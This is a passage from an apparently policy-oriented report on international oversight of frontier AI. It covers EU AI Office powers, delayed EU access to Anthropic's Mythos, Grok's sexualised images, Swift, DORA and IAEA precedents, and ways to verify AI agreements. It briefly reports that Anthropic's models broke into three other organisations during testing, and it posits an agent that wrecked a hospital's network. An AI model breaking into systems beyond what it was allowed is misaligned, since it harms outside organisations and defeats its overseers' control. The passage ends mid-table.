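The amendments strengthened the AI Office's position over AI systems, the products that companies build on models. They did not change the duty to appoint a representative, the three powers over models or the fines for model providers. With some exceptions, such as systems for police and banks, the office alone now supervises any system that a company builds on its own model. It also supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. A Polish regulator worried about an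 American developer's chatbot would therefore have to ask the AI Office to act, and might wait four months to hear whether it would. The developer would deal with one supervisor instead of 27.

The office can order these companies to give it access to their systems and to keep records. It can enter their premises and question their staff. If a company resists, the office can impose a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover.

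But the right of entry covers only premises "located in the Union". An AI Office inspector can enter a developer's Dublin office, but not its San Francisco office or the data centre in Abu Dhabi. For anything outside the EU, the AI Office depends on what the company sends under threat of fines and exclusion from the EU market.

### The EU's five-month wait for Mythos

Europe's attempt to examine Anthropic's Mythos shows that a large market gives regulators little influence before a model is on sale. Anthropic previewed the model in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations. Mythos was unusually good at finding software flaws, and Anthropic wanted these organisations to repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. The first group included 12 American technology companies and 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a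 wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and published its findings within about a week of the announcement. Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about their contacts with Anthropic, and only Germany's confirmed it was in talks. The German agency had learned something about how the model worked but had not been able to test it.

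In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its cybersecurity model unprompted. By then, the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times but had received no offer of access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Regnier avoided a question about whether the Commission had asked for access to Mythos.

At the end of May, Anthropic offered to let the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, join the selected organisations. ENISA would be the first public body among them from outside the United States and Britain. The two sides still had to agree on terms, including how much Anthropic would learn about European computer systems while ENISA used the model to search them for flaws. Clubic's *Claude Mythos arrive à l'ENISA, mais l'Europe veut garder ses données* adds that Anthropic wanted the US government's approval before giving any foreign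 government access.

Accounts differ on whether ENISA then got access to the model. PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave it access at the start of June. But ENISA's spokeswoman told reporters at the time that the terms were still under discussion, so the agency more likely had only an offer.

The US directive of 12 June, which barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, then complicated the talks. The Commission responded that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners (Techzine, *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*), and the EU raised the matter in Washington. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early users, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept the preview version throughout. Washington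 eased the restrictions within weeks, but foreign institutions still did not know whether they would get Mythos.

On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, about three months after selected partners had received it. ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

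Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped to draft the AI Act, told Politico in April that the EU had been sidelined because Mythos was not on the EU market. If Anthropic had released it there, the company would have had binding obligations. The Commission could not yet have enforced them, since its powers began only in August, but it would have been negotiating with a company that knew those powers were coming.

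ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, eventually negotiated access to Mythos. It can use the model to look for flaws in European systems, but access gives it no say over when or how Anthropic releases the next one. Britain got access earlier, without a larger market or stronger law than the EU. It had an institute with more than 100 technical staff, whose findings were useful to the developers.

The Act's dependence on a market release also has a perverse effect. A developer has good reason to withhold a model it thinks is dangerous, and states of use have the least power to examine a model while it is withheld.

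### Grok's sexualised images

States of use have much more influence over a product once the public has it. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Grok's developer, xAI, is American, and most of the governments that objected had no authority over its engineers or servers.

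Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X under the country's online safety law. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the European Commission opened another investigation later that month under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In February French prosecutors searched X's offices in Paris.

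X changed the product while most of this was still going on. In mid-January it announced that Grok's account on the network would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, for users everywhere. It also blocked users from generating new images of real people in such clothes, but only in countries where this was illegal. Malaysia and Indonesia restored access within weeks, after X promised further safeguards.

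It is hard to tell how much of this any one government caused, since California's attorney general was also investigating and the public was furious. Still, Malaysia, with only about 35 million people, could act against the service within days without asking Washington for help.

The country-by-country block also shows that a market rule cannot protect people from users in other countries. If Indonesia bans such images and X complies there, a man in a country without a ban can still make one of a woman in Jakarta and send it to her employer, because the Indonesian rule only controls what people in Indonesia can do with Grok.

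The EU has since regulated the design of the product. From 2 December 2026, the 2026 amendments to the AI Act ban AI systems made to produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The ban also covers a general system if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent them. A company could still sell a safer version in Europe and a looser one elsewhere, but it would have to maintain both.

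### Clearview and the limits of a fine

The American company Clearview AI collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet, including pictures of people in Britain, and built a search tool that identifies a person from a photograph. In 2022 Britain's data-protection regulator fined it about £7.5 million and ordered it to delete British residents' data. By then the company had no British customers and was serving police forces and other government bodies abroad.

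A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023. It accepted that the tool helped Clearview's clients to monitor people in Britain, but held that British data-protection law did not extend to work done for foreign governments. In October 2025 a higher court, the Upper Tribunal, disagreed. It held that the law can cover a foreign company whose work relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain, even if its clients do the monitoring, and that serving foreign governments did not exempt a private company. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide Clearview's other objections to the fine.

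Britain was an affected state here, not a state of use, because the law applied to Clearview through the people in the photographs. Brazil could write a similar law for AI agents, covering any company whose agent acts on computers in Brazil. Brazil would then have a claim against the French developer even if the developer sold only to Egyptians.

Fines against foreign companies can be hard to collect. Regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined Clearview a total of more than €90 million, and the company has largely ignored them. It has no European sales and apparently no significant assets there to seize. Wide legal reach is therefore much less useful against a company with no business or assets in the country.

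### How many states have such powers

Few governments have anything like the EU's powers over models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines rules adopted or published by the end of July 2026. It defines "middle powers" as places that have no frontier developer but still influence how others deploy models, for instance through market size. Its sample includes Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, the UAE, Britain and the EU itself.

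They sorted the rules into four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had rules in at least three of these areas, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. The rest were in documents such as guidance, strategies and draft bills.

Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required model developers to have their models evaluated. Several jurisdictions have bodies that test models, but almost none of these bodies can act on their findings. Prohibitions were nearly four times as likely to concern how someone uses a system as what the system can do. Regulators with rules about use usually cannot act until someone has misused a model.

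The survey leaves out national security law, voluntary commitments by companies, and countries such as Indonesia and Malaysia. It also counts only rules aimed at general-purpose AI or its particular risks, but a government can block a website under an ordinary communications law. Many more states can therefore block a service than can find out beforehand whether they should. More states may soon join the EU in the second group, since Schwab and colleagues count Kenya's and Nigeria's draft rules among the most demanding for providers.

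### Whether small markets can do the same

One objection is that this kind of oversight favours rich and populous states. If Europe threatens to exclude a developer, a large part of the developer's revenue may be at stake. A developer excluded from Malawi may hardly notice, while Malawian doctors and programmers lose a tool they need.

Small countries might benefit from European rules without any power of their own. When the EU's data-protection law took effect, many companies rebuilt their systems to comply and then used them everywhere. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether this will happen with AI. Some expect it won't, because a developer can sell the same model worldwide and give the extra documentation only to Europeans. Others expect it will, because the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, and making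 a separate version for each market would cost too much.

Each view is probably right about some rules. If the EU requires a developer to train a model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, Malawi is likely to get the same model. If the EU requires the developer to send a report to the AI Office, Malawi gets nothing unless the office shares the report. X likewise responded to the Grok complaints by applying one restriction to everyone and another only where the law required it.

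Countries can also bargain as a group. A regional group in Africa or Southeast Asia could set common conditions and appoint one representative to deal with developers. Agreeing on those conditions would take years, and members that wanted investment might undercut the others. Still, a company would find it harder to leave a whole region than to leave Malawi alone.

### Models that stay inside the company

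A developer can use a powerful model for its own research without selling it to anyone. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so states where AI services are used might have no authority over the most capable systems. Such models can still harm outsiders. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three other organisations during testing.

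The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although a test that accidentally extends beyond the laboratory fits that description poorly. The Decoder notes that EU guidelines also treat internal use as a market release when it is essential to a product or service offered in the EU, or when it affects the rights of people there. If a developer uses an unreleased model to run its European customer accounts, for example, the Commission has a good argument that the Act applies.

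A state of use has a weaker case for overseeing a model that a company in California uses only internally, to design other models. The state could make disclosure of internal models a condition of selling the public ones. A company that earns billions in Europe might accept this, but regulators in Brussels could not check whether its list was complete. The home state and the host state are much better placed to oversee purely internal models.

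### Conflicting orders

Companies could face 190 sets of rules if every state set its own. Many of the differences would be tolerable. A developer can label AI-generated pictures in Europe and leave the label off elsewhere, or follow the strictest rule everywhere if that is cheaper. Food exporters and carmakers already deal with different rules in different countries, although start-ups have fewer lawyers to help them do so.

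The serious problem arises when one order makes it illegal to obey another. Suppose the Commission asks Anthropic to let the Commission's experts evaluate a model, but a US directive like the one in June forbids the company to give any foreigner access without a licence. Anthropic would have to break American law or risk a European fine. It could withdraw the model from Europe, but then Europeans would lose the service and the Commission would learn nothing about it.

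Governments can reduce such conflicts by accepting one another's test results, or by letting a lead overseer act for several of them, as the EU does for some companies that operate across its internal borders. They could also agree that licence rules will always give allied regulators access. All of these require cooperation, so a state's power over its market is less independent than it first appears.

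### Retaliation

A country that enforces its rules against foreign companies may face retaliation from their home state. After the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under its competition rules for digital platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would face serious consequences (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The same article reports that researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use its new AI powers with confidence, arguing that the rules would lose credibility if it never imposed penalties.

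The threat makes it riskier for the EU to set terms for its own market, but does not show that it lacks the right to do so. Officials who fear tariffs might settle for another round of letters. Europe also depends on American models, so the United States could respond by cutting off access, and the June directive showed how quickly this can happen.

After the shutdown, European researchers disagreed about how to reduce this dependence. Some wanted heavy joint investment in European models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that Europe could compete, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. He preferred to secure access through contracts linked to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Europe would then use its role as a host of data centres to protect its access to the services it buys.

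A regulator can make retaliation harder to justify by applying the same rules to local, Chinese and American companies and publishing its reasons. It can also act alongside others, as several governments did over Grok, so that no single country stands out as a target. The EU is large enough to retaliate itself, but a small country that exports mainly to the United States might well drop a justified case to avoid a tariff.

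## The case for shared oversight and an international inspectorate

In the hospital case, the UAE can cut off the electricity, France can question the engineers and Egypt can set the terms of sale. None of these countries can do all three, and Brazil cannot do any of them. Supporters of shared oversight would leave each power where it is most useful and have the governments agree beforehand on who examines what and who receives the results.

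Governments already share oversight in two ways. They let one authority supervise a company on behalf of many, as central banks do, or they set up an international body with its own inspectors, as they did for nuclear material.

### How central banks oversee Swift

More than 11,000 banks and other institutions use Swift to send one another payment instructions. If it failed for a week, payments would stall around the world, so almost every central bank has a reason to check on it. But Swift is a single Belgian cooperative and could hardly handle a separate inspection from each of them.

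In 1997 the central banks of the G10, a group of rich countries, formally agreed to oversee Swift together, with the National Bank of Belgium as lead overseer because Swift has its headquarters there. Nikolaï Boeckx, who runs this work at the bank, describes the arrangement in Financial Forum's *Swift cooperative oversight group operational risks high-level expectations (HLE)*. A Belgian team follows Swift's projects day to day and passes information to the other overseers. Specialists from the G10 central banks do the technical fieldwork, and their senior officials set the strategy and make the decisions. A larger group of G20 central banks, chosen partly by share of Swift's traffic, discusses the conclusions and priorities.

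The overseers decide by consensus and work through memoranda of understanding that the Belgian bank has signed with Swift and with each partner. If Swift rejected a recommendation, they would have to rely mainly on persuasion. They don't license Swift, and the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2005) states that their oversight gives Swift no approval or certification and that Swift remains responsible for its own security. Boeckx reported plans for a Belgian law to provide a "legal backstop", once the overseers had agreed on its content.

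Persuasion works partly because many of the overseers also supervise the banks that own Swift, but it doesn't restrain the overseers' own governments. In June 2006 newspapers revealed that the US Treasury had been using subpoenas since 2001 to obtain payment records from Swift's American data centre. The National Bank of Belgium's public clarification, *Oversight of SWIFT* (2006), explained that central banks oversaw Swift to protect financial stability, and that other authorities were responsible for customers' privacy. Swift later opened a data centre in Switzerland so that it could keep messages between European banks out of the United States.

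### Home and host supervisors of international banks

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International had its registered seat in Luxembourg, its management in London and offices in dozens of countries. No supervisor had a full view of the business before regulators closed it for fraud in 1991. Partly because of such failures, the authorities that supervise a large international bank now meet in a supervisory college. After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 governments called for a college for every major cross-border bank.

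A bank's home supervisor is in the parent bank's country, and its host supervisors are in the countries where it has branches or subsidiaries. A host country in banking therefore resembles a country where an AI service is used more than one that has a data centre.

The home supervisor chairs the college and sees the whole group's accounts. It shares its risk assessment with the hosts, although those with a small part of the business may get only a summary. The college itself usually makes no decisions; the home supervisor sets requirements for the group, and each host sets them for subsidiaries in its own country. If they disagree, each can act within its own territory, for example by ordering a subsidiary to keep more money locally.

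The European Union has gone further. Its supervisors have four months to reach a joint decision on how much capital a bank and its subsidiaries must hold. During that time, any of them can refer a dispute to the European Banking Authority, whose ruling binds them. If they neither agree nor refer the dispute, the home supervisor decides for the group and the host supervisors decide for the subsidiaries in their countries.

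A foreign bank's branch is riskier for the host country than a subsidiary because it is legally part of the foreign bank. Before 2008, the Icelandic bank Landsbanki used branches to collect savings from hundreds of thousands of people in Britain and the Netherlands, and Iceland's small supervisory authority had the main responsibility for checking them. When the bank collapsed, Iceland's deposit insurance could not cover the losses, and Britain froze the bank's assets under an anti-terrorism law. An AI service sold from abroad is more like a branch than a subsidiary, because the country where it is used has customers to protect but often no local company with its own assets to regulate.

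### The EU's lead overseers for cloud companies

The closest existing model for shared oversight of AI infrastructure is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, which has applied since January 2025. Banks and insurers depend on a few technology companies, and before DORA each national supervisor could see only its own banks' contracts with them. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, now jointly decide which providers are critical. Their first list, from November 2025, had 19 companies (HSF Kramer's *European Supervisory Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA*), including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

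Each critical provider has one of the three authorities as its lead overseer. Under *Article 31 Designation of critical ICT third-party service providers* (2022), which Springlex reproduces online, the role goes to the authority whose sector accounts for the largest share of the assets of the provider's financial customers, regardless of the provider's nationality. EIOPA, the insurance authority, explains on its website that a joint examination team of staff from the EU authorities and national supervisors carries out the oversight. A forum of senior supervisors from across the EU prepares collective recommendations and keeps the approach consistent.

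The lead overseer can demand information, open investigations, inspect sites and impose penalty payments (Few-Wiegratz (2026), in *DORA ESA Oversight Framework*). The penalties can reach 1 per cent of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover for each day it withholds information or obstructs an inspection. But the lead overseer can only recommend changes to the provider's systems, and the provider may refuse if it explains why. National supervisors then decide whether the risk is acceptable for their banks and, as a last resort, can order a bank to stop using the service.

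This division of power is clever because a cloud company can ignore a recommendation from regulators in Paris or Frankfurt more easily than the loss of its banking customers. A similar rule for AI could let one authority examine a model on behalf of many countries, while each country decides whether its hospitals and power companies may use it.

Like other regulators, the lead overseer under DORA has limited powers abroad. It may inspect a site outside the EU that serves European financial firms only if the company consents and the foreign authorities, once notified, do not object. It must also be sure that foreign partners will keep information confidential. Before agreeing to exchange information with British regulators, the EU authorities compared Britain's confidentiality laws with their own and found them equivalent. The first list of providers overseen under DORA included neither OpenAI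 nor Anthropic. DORA also covers only the reliability of services to financial firms, not the harm a model might cause to others.

### When the lead overseer protects its own companies

A lead overseer may go easy on companies that bring its country jobs and tax revenue. Ireland has faced this accusation for years. Google, Meta and other American companies have their European headquarters there, so EU data-protection law makes the Irish regulator their lead overseer.

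In December 2020 the Irish regulator proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million for telling users too little about what it did with their data. Several other countries' regulators objected. In 2021 the board on which they all sit ruled against the Irish regulator on important points, and the fine rose to €225 million. In 2022 the Irish regulator wanted to order Meta to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States, but thought a fine would be disproportionate. The following year the board required it to fine Meta, and the fine was €1.2 billion.

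Both cases show that partners can correct a lead overseer if they see its draft decision and can outvote it. Neither proves favouritism, since the Irish regulator had legal arguments for its position. It had to obey because EU law and the EU's courts backed the board. Swift's overseers have no comparable backing, though they may need it less, because Swift's owners are banks from all over the world and Belgium gains little by shielding them.

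If the lead overseer of frontier AI were chosen by where developers have their headquarters, it would usually be the United States, which in September wanted to test new models before Britain's institute did. Choosing by number of users might give the role to the EU or India, but neither can compel an American developer's engineers in the United States to answer questions. The home state could lead the technical work if its partners had a right to the full results and could order a second test when they doubted the first. The second test would still depend on the home state letting the testers in.

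### Certifying states instead of companies

Another proposal, jurisdictional certification (Trager and colleagues, 2023), would check governments rather than companies. An international organisation would write AI safety standards and certify states that had put them into law and enforced them. To keep its certificate, a state would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares this with the EU's AI Act, which keeps non-compliant systems off the European market.

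Trager renewed the proposal in Foreign Affairs on 3 December (Trager 2026, Greek translation, *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*). The standards would include a ban on models with serious biological risks, compulsory external safety tests and strict supervision of self-improving AI, according to a Bulgarian summary, *„Сив списък“ за AI като при прането на пари*. No international inspector would enter a company. Trager thinks that a summit declaration could establish the organisation and that it could be running within months.

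His main precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries created in 1989 to fight money laundering. It is not based on a treaty and cannot fine anyone. It sends assessors to examine each country's laws and how well they work, and puts countries with serious gaps on a public "grey" or "black" list. Banks elsewhere then become wary of doing business there. About 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards.

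The UAE was placed on the Financial Action Task Force's grey list in March 2022, stepped up investigations and penalties for money laundering, and was removed in February 2024. The same pressure might persuade a country that hosts large data centres to record who rents its chips, since losing access to foreign models and hardware would hurt it more than a poor rating from a bank assessor.

Powerful countries are harder to pressure. In 2016 the task force gave the United States its lowest grade for identifying the real owners of American companies. Failing to identify them leaves a serious gap in any defence against money laundering, but the task force did not put the country on either list. A certifier of AI rules would face a worse version of this problem. If it refused to certify the United States, members would have to restrict trade with the country that supplies most of their best models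 and chips, and many would leave the scheme instead. Certification can therefore probably discipline hosts and smaller developers' home states much better than it can discipline the United States or China.

An inspectorate that examines governments rather than companies can also miss a dangerous company, because a state with good laws and a competent regulator might still have a laboratory that lies to the regulator.

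### What IAEA inspectors may do

Nuclear safeguards involve on-site inspectors, but only to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Plant safety falls under a separate treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Each state signs an agreement with the IAEA, declares what material it has and where, and keeps records of it. Inspectors visit the declared plants, count and measure the material, take samples, and install seals and cameras that would reveal tampering. About once a year, the agency draws a conclusion about each state.

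After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned how much this system could miss. Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings close to ones they had visited regularly. Governments responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which a state may add to its agreement. The protocol does three things:

- It widens the declaration. The state must also report uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, and every building on a nuclear site.
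- It widens access. Inspectors can go to places beyond the declared plants, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting.
- It lets inspectors wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material, which can show that someone handled it there years earlier.

The state can cover equipment or restrict inspectors' movement to protect commercial secrets, provided inspectors can still check what they came to check. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force.

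International nuclear inspections depend on states' consent. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accept inspections only at particular sites. North Korea joined, refused a special inspection in 1993 and announced its final withdrawal in 2003. Any member can leave with three months' notice. The five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, choose which civilian facilities, if any, to offer for inspection.

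Copying that exemption would defeat the purpose of an AI inspectorate, because almost all frontier developers are in the United States and China. An agency based on the nuclear model could count the chips in Kenya but might need permission to enter the American and Chinese data centres that worry Kenyans most.

### Iran's closed sites

When a state breaks its agreement, the IAEA can report it to the UN Security Council but cannot punish it (Wasil, 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*). In the 2000s such a report led to sanctions on Iran, then to negotiations, and finally to the 2015 agreement under which Iran limited its nuclear work and accepted much closer inspection. The United States left the agreement in 2018.

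Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and again in the war that began in February 2026. Inspectors have not returned to the key sites since the first strikes. In September 2026 they visited the power station at Bushehr, but no other facility (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. Nobody outside Iran can now verify where that uranium is. In November the agency reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material.

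The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, replied in November that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war ended for good and Iran's conditions were met (Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*).

So the inspections stopped when other governments most wanted to know what was there. They were still useful, because without them nobody would have a reliable figure for the missing uranium, and the refusal is itself a warning. But an AI inspectorate would have less time to act on a warning. Uranium at 60 per cent still needs further enrichment and a working bomb design, while someone who has copied a model's weights out of a closed data centre can run them the same day.

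The war gives states that host data centres another reason to hesitate over international inspection. If the UAE disperses its planned campus to protect it from attack, it might not want to give an international body a list of the new sites and their equipment, in case Iran obtained the list.

The Security Council would be poorly suited to enforcing AI rules. The United States and China are both permanent members, so either could block a resolution against itself or an ally. According to Wasil, Russia did this for Syria after the chemical-weapons inspectorate found Syria in violation. Many AI proposals would copy that inspectorate's power to carry out a "challenge inspection", which can begin 12 hours after notice, but no member requested one in the chemical-weapons treaty's first 25 years.

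### Which nuclear tools might work on AI

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) lists 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and examines them one at a time, rather than asking whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". It groups the tools by the source of their information: the state itself, the agency's own inspections and measurements, or other sources such as the news and third countries. The agency compares all three to detect false declarations, checking what a state reports against photographs, trade records and samples.

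For each tool, Krawec looked for an equivalent for AI models and another for computing hardware. She then considered how technically complex it would be, whether it would need several governments to cooperate, who would be willing to introduce it, and whether they could do so within a year. She discusses three tools in detail, one for each level of feasibility:

| IAEA tool | Possible AI version | Feasibility |
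|---|---|---|
| A database of public information about nuclear activities, which analysts check by hand | A public database of model releases, research papers, patents, leaks and chip shipments | High, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
| Voluntary reports by states beyond what their agreements require | Extra disclosures by developers, such as known misuse, test results and computing used | Medium, because companies already publish some of this but can stop |
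| A complete list of the nuclear material at a facility | A confidential list of the chips and other hardware in a data centre | Low, because an international body would need power to demand it |

The ratings are one analyst's judgement of how soon somebody could introduce each tool. Ranking the tools by how much they would reveal would nearly reverse the order. A database of public reports would probably miss a secret training run, but a verified list of chips would at least show who had enough hardware for one.

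The low rating for hardware lists also depends on who asks for them. No international body can demand them today, but the United States, as a chip supplier, already collects part of this information through licence conditions and exporter reports. Host states could demand the rest under their own law and share the lists with one another before any treaty creates an agency to receive them.

### Who would inspect what

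Proposals for an AI agency or treaty differ most in how close outsiders would get to the machines:

| Proposal | What outsiders could do | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Trager | Examine a state's laws and regulators | Government offices, with no international inspectors in companies |
| Belfield | Monitor chips remotely, and later inspect a random sample on site | The largest clusters of AI chips |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Audit models, security and management, and pause development if the risk is unacceptable | Developers whose models exceed a set amount of training computation |

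*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would grow in stages. National institutes would first test models and agree on standards, remote monitoring would follow, and inspectors would come last. Belfield notes that the IAEA took 13 years from its founding to adopt a model agreement on inspections. A second treaty would forbid members to export advanced chips to states that did not comply, so the agency would not have to depend on the Security Council. Belfield expects American allies to set it up without China.

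The export ban makes this proposal stronger than most, but in practice its strength would come from the states that supply the chips. They already set such conditions, as the United States does for nuclear fuel in its 123 agreements. An agency would give buyers published criteria instead of a private deal with Washington. That would help a country like the UAE, whose national champion cannot tell what it must do to keep its chips after April.

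Scholefield and colleagues would give the most drastic power, pausing a model's development, to a network of national AI safety institutes. But they also report that an institute may be able to run tests that need deep access and security clearance only on models developed in its own country. The other institutes would then have to accept its results, and the home state would again be examining its own companies.

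Some proposals would take the most powerful models away from companies. One reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues would let only a joint international laboratory train models with more than 10<sup>23</sup> calculations and would bar everyone from exceeding 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023, at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Frontier developers have since passed the upper limit, so a treaty that adopted it now would require shutting down existing products.

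Limits on computation appeal to inspectors because inspectors can count chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses such a limit as a proxy for danger because nobody yet knows enough about AI safety to base approval on a developer's evidence that its model is safe. The proxy becomes less accurate over time, since developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. A treaty body would have to lower the limit regularly, and each reduction would put some member's companies under new restrictions.

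On 22 September 2026, the Dutch government published a call by the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission for compulsory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* describes what appears to be the same plan, naming Finland and Norway among its backers and mentioning risk assessments before release. In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for a body to set standards for containing AI systems capable of hacking (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). They also wanted developers to keep new frontier models isolated from outside networks at first.

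### Inspecting a data centre without seeing the weights

Unlike a nuclear inspector, who cannot take a reactor away, an AI inspector with enough access could leave with a copy of a model that cost billions to train. A foreign intelligence service could also use the inspector to get one. Companies and governments would both resist inspections, as they have before. Belfield recalls that American drug companies, fearing for their trade secrets, lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no inspectorate.

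Researchers have looked for checks that reveal less. Belfield describes one in which an auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to a randomly chosen chip. If the answer arrives late, the chip may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is working on. The delay can also expose a smuggled chip, because a signal takes longer to travel farther. Inspectors on site could check only that nobody had tampered with the chips.

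*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten methods for detecting forbidden training runs and secret data centres, and sorts them partly by how much access they need. Other governments can use satellites, customs records and electricity data without the suspected state's permission. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and developers need its approval. Tracking built into chips requires rules about the hardware. Scholefield and colleagues warn that owners might have to refit or replace chips already in use.

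These methods suit an agreement about how much computing power anyone may use. If a treaty bans training runs above a certain size, an inspector does not need to know what a model has learned. The methods work much less well for a case like the Brazilian hospital's. The agent that wrecked its network might have been using a few dozen chips, all declared and in the right place. Someone would have had to test the agent beforehand to find out that it was dangerous, and the more thorough tests need access to the model's inner workings.

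Inspectors could do this work in a secure room at the developer's offices, on machines with no outside connection, and take away only their written findings. Companies have let Britain's institute, a government body they trust, run thorough tests. It is harder to imagine OpenAI trusting an international team with Chinese and Russian members, or DeepSeek trusting one with Americans.

### The American refusal

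On 22 September António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a multilateral framework to manage AI's risks. Later that day President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026)). The next day Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator" (MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*). At the same meeting the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged governments to cooperate on the risks (Anews' *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’* (2026)).

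Kratsios's argument was partly democratic. Americans' elected representatives would make rules for Americans, and other countries should do the same for their own people. Voters can remove a Congress that regulates badly but not an international agency. This is a reasonable objection to a body that could write binding rules by itself, but a much weaker one to a body that only checks whether states keep their promises. His argument also does nothing for a Brazilian harmed by a model that American voters are happy with. And the administration has been less committed to country-by-country rules when the rules are American, as its November rule on data centres abroad shows.

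China, by contrast, does not oppose oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Beijing risks little by taking that position while Washington is certain to refuse, and nobody has tested whether China would let foreign inspectors into its data centres. When Trump and Xi met a few days after the speech, they agreed on a channel for discussing AI incidents but not on access to each other's work. "I'm not looking to open it up," Trump told reporters (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

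Attitudes to inspections could change. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that governments accepted IAEA inspections, an unprecedented intrusion at the time, because their leaders feared nuclear war. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at one in three or higher. Trump mocked warnings about AI in his UN speech, so on this theory he has no reason to accept similar intrusion, though a serious accident might give him or a successor one. Finke also recommends letting members leave an AI agreement with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre.

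Without the United States, an inspectorate could not enter the sites where American companies develop their models, and it could not control most of the chips. The 21 governments could still pool the powers they already have. Those with data centres could open them, including the ones American companies run, to a joint inspection team, because a host does not need American consent to admit inspectors to a building on its own territory. Those with large markets could appoint one body to test every model on sale and agree to act on its findings. The inspectors would learn little about how a model was made, but Brazil could join without waiting for an American president to change position.

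## Whether an AI data centre resembles a hazardous plant

Nuclear law ties most rights to a plant's location. Supporters of host states and affected states want similar rules for AI, so their argument depends on location mattering about as much for a data centre as for a reactor. The claims of home states and states of use depend much less on where the servers are.

### A reactor and a data centre compared

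| Property | Nuclear reactor | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
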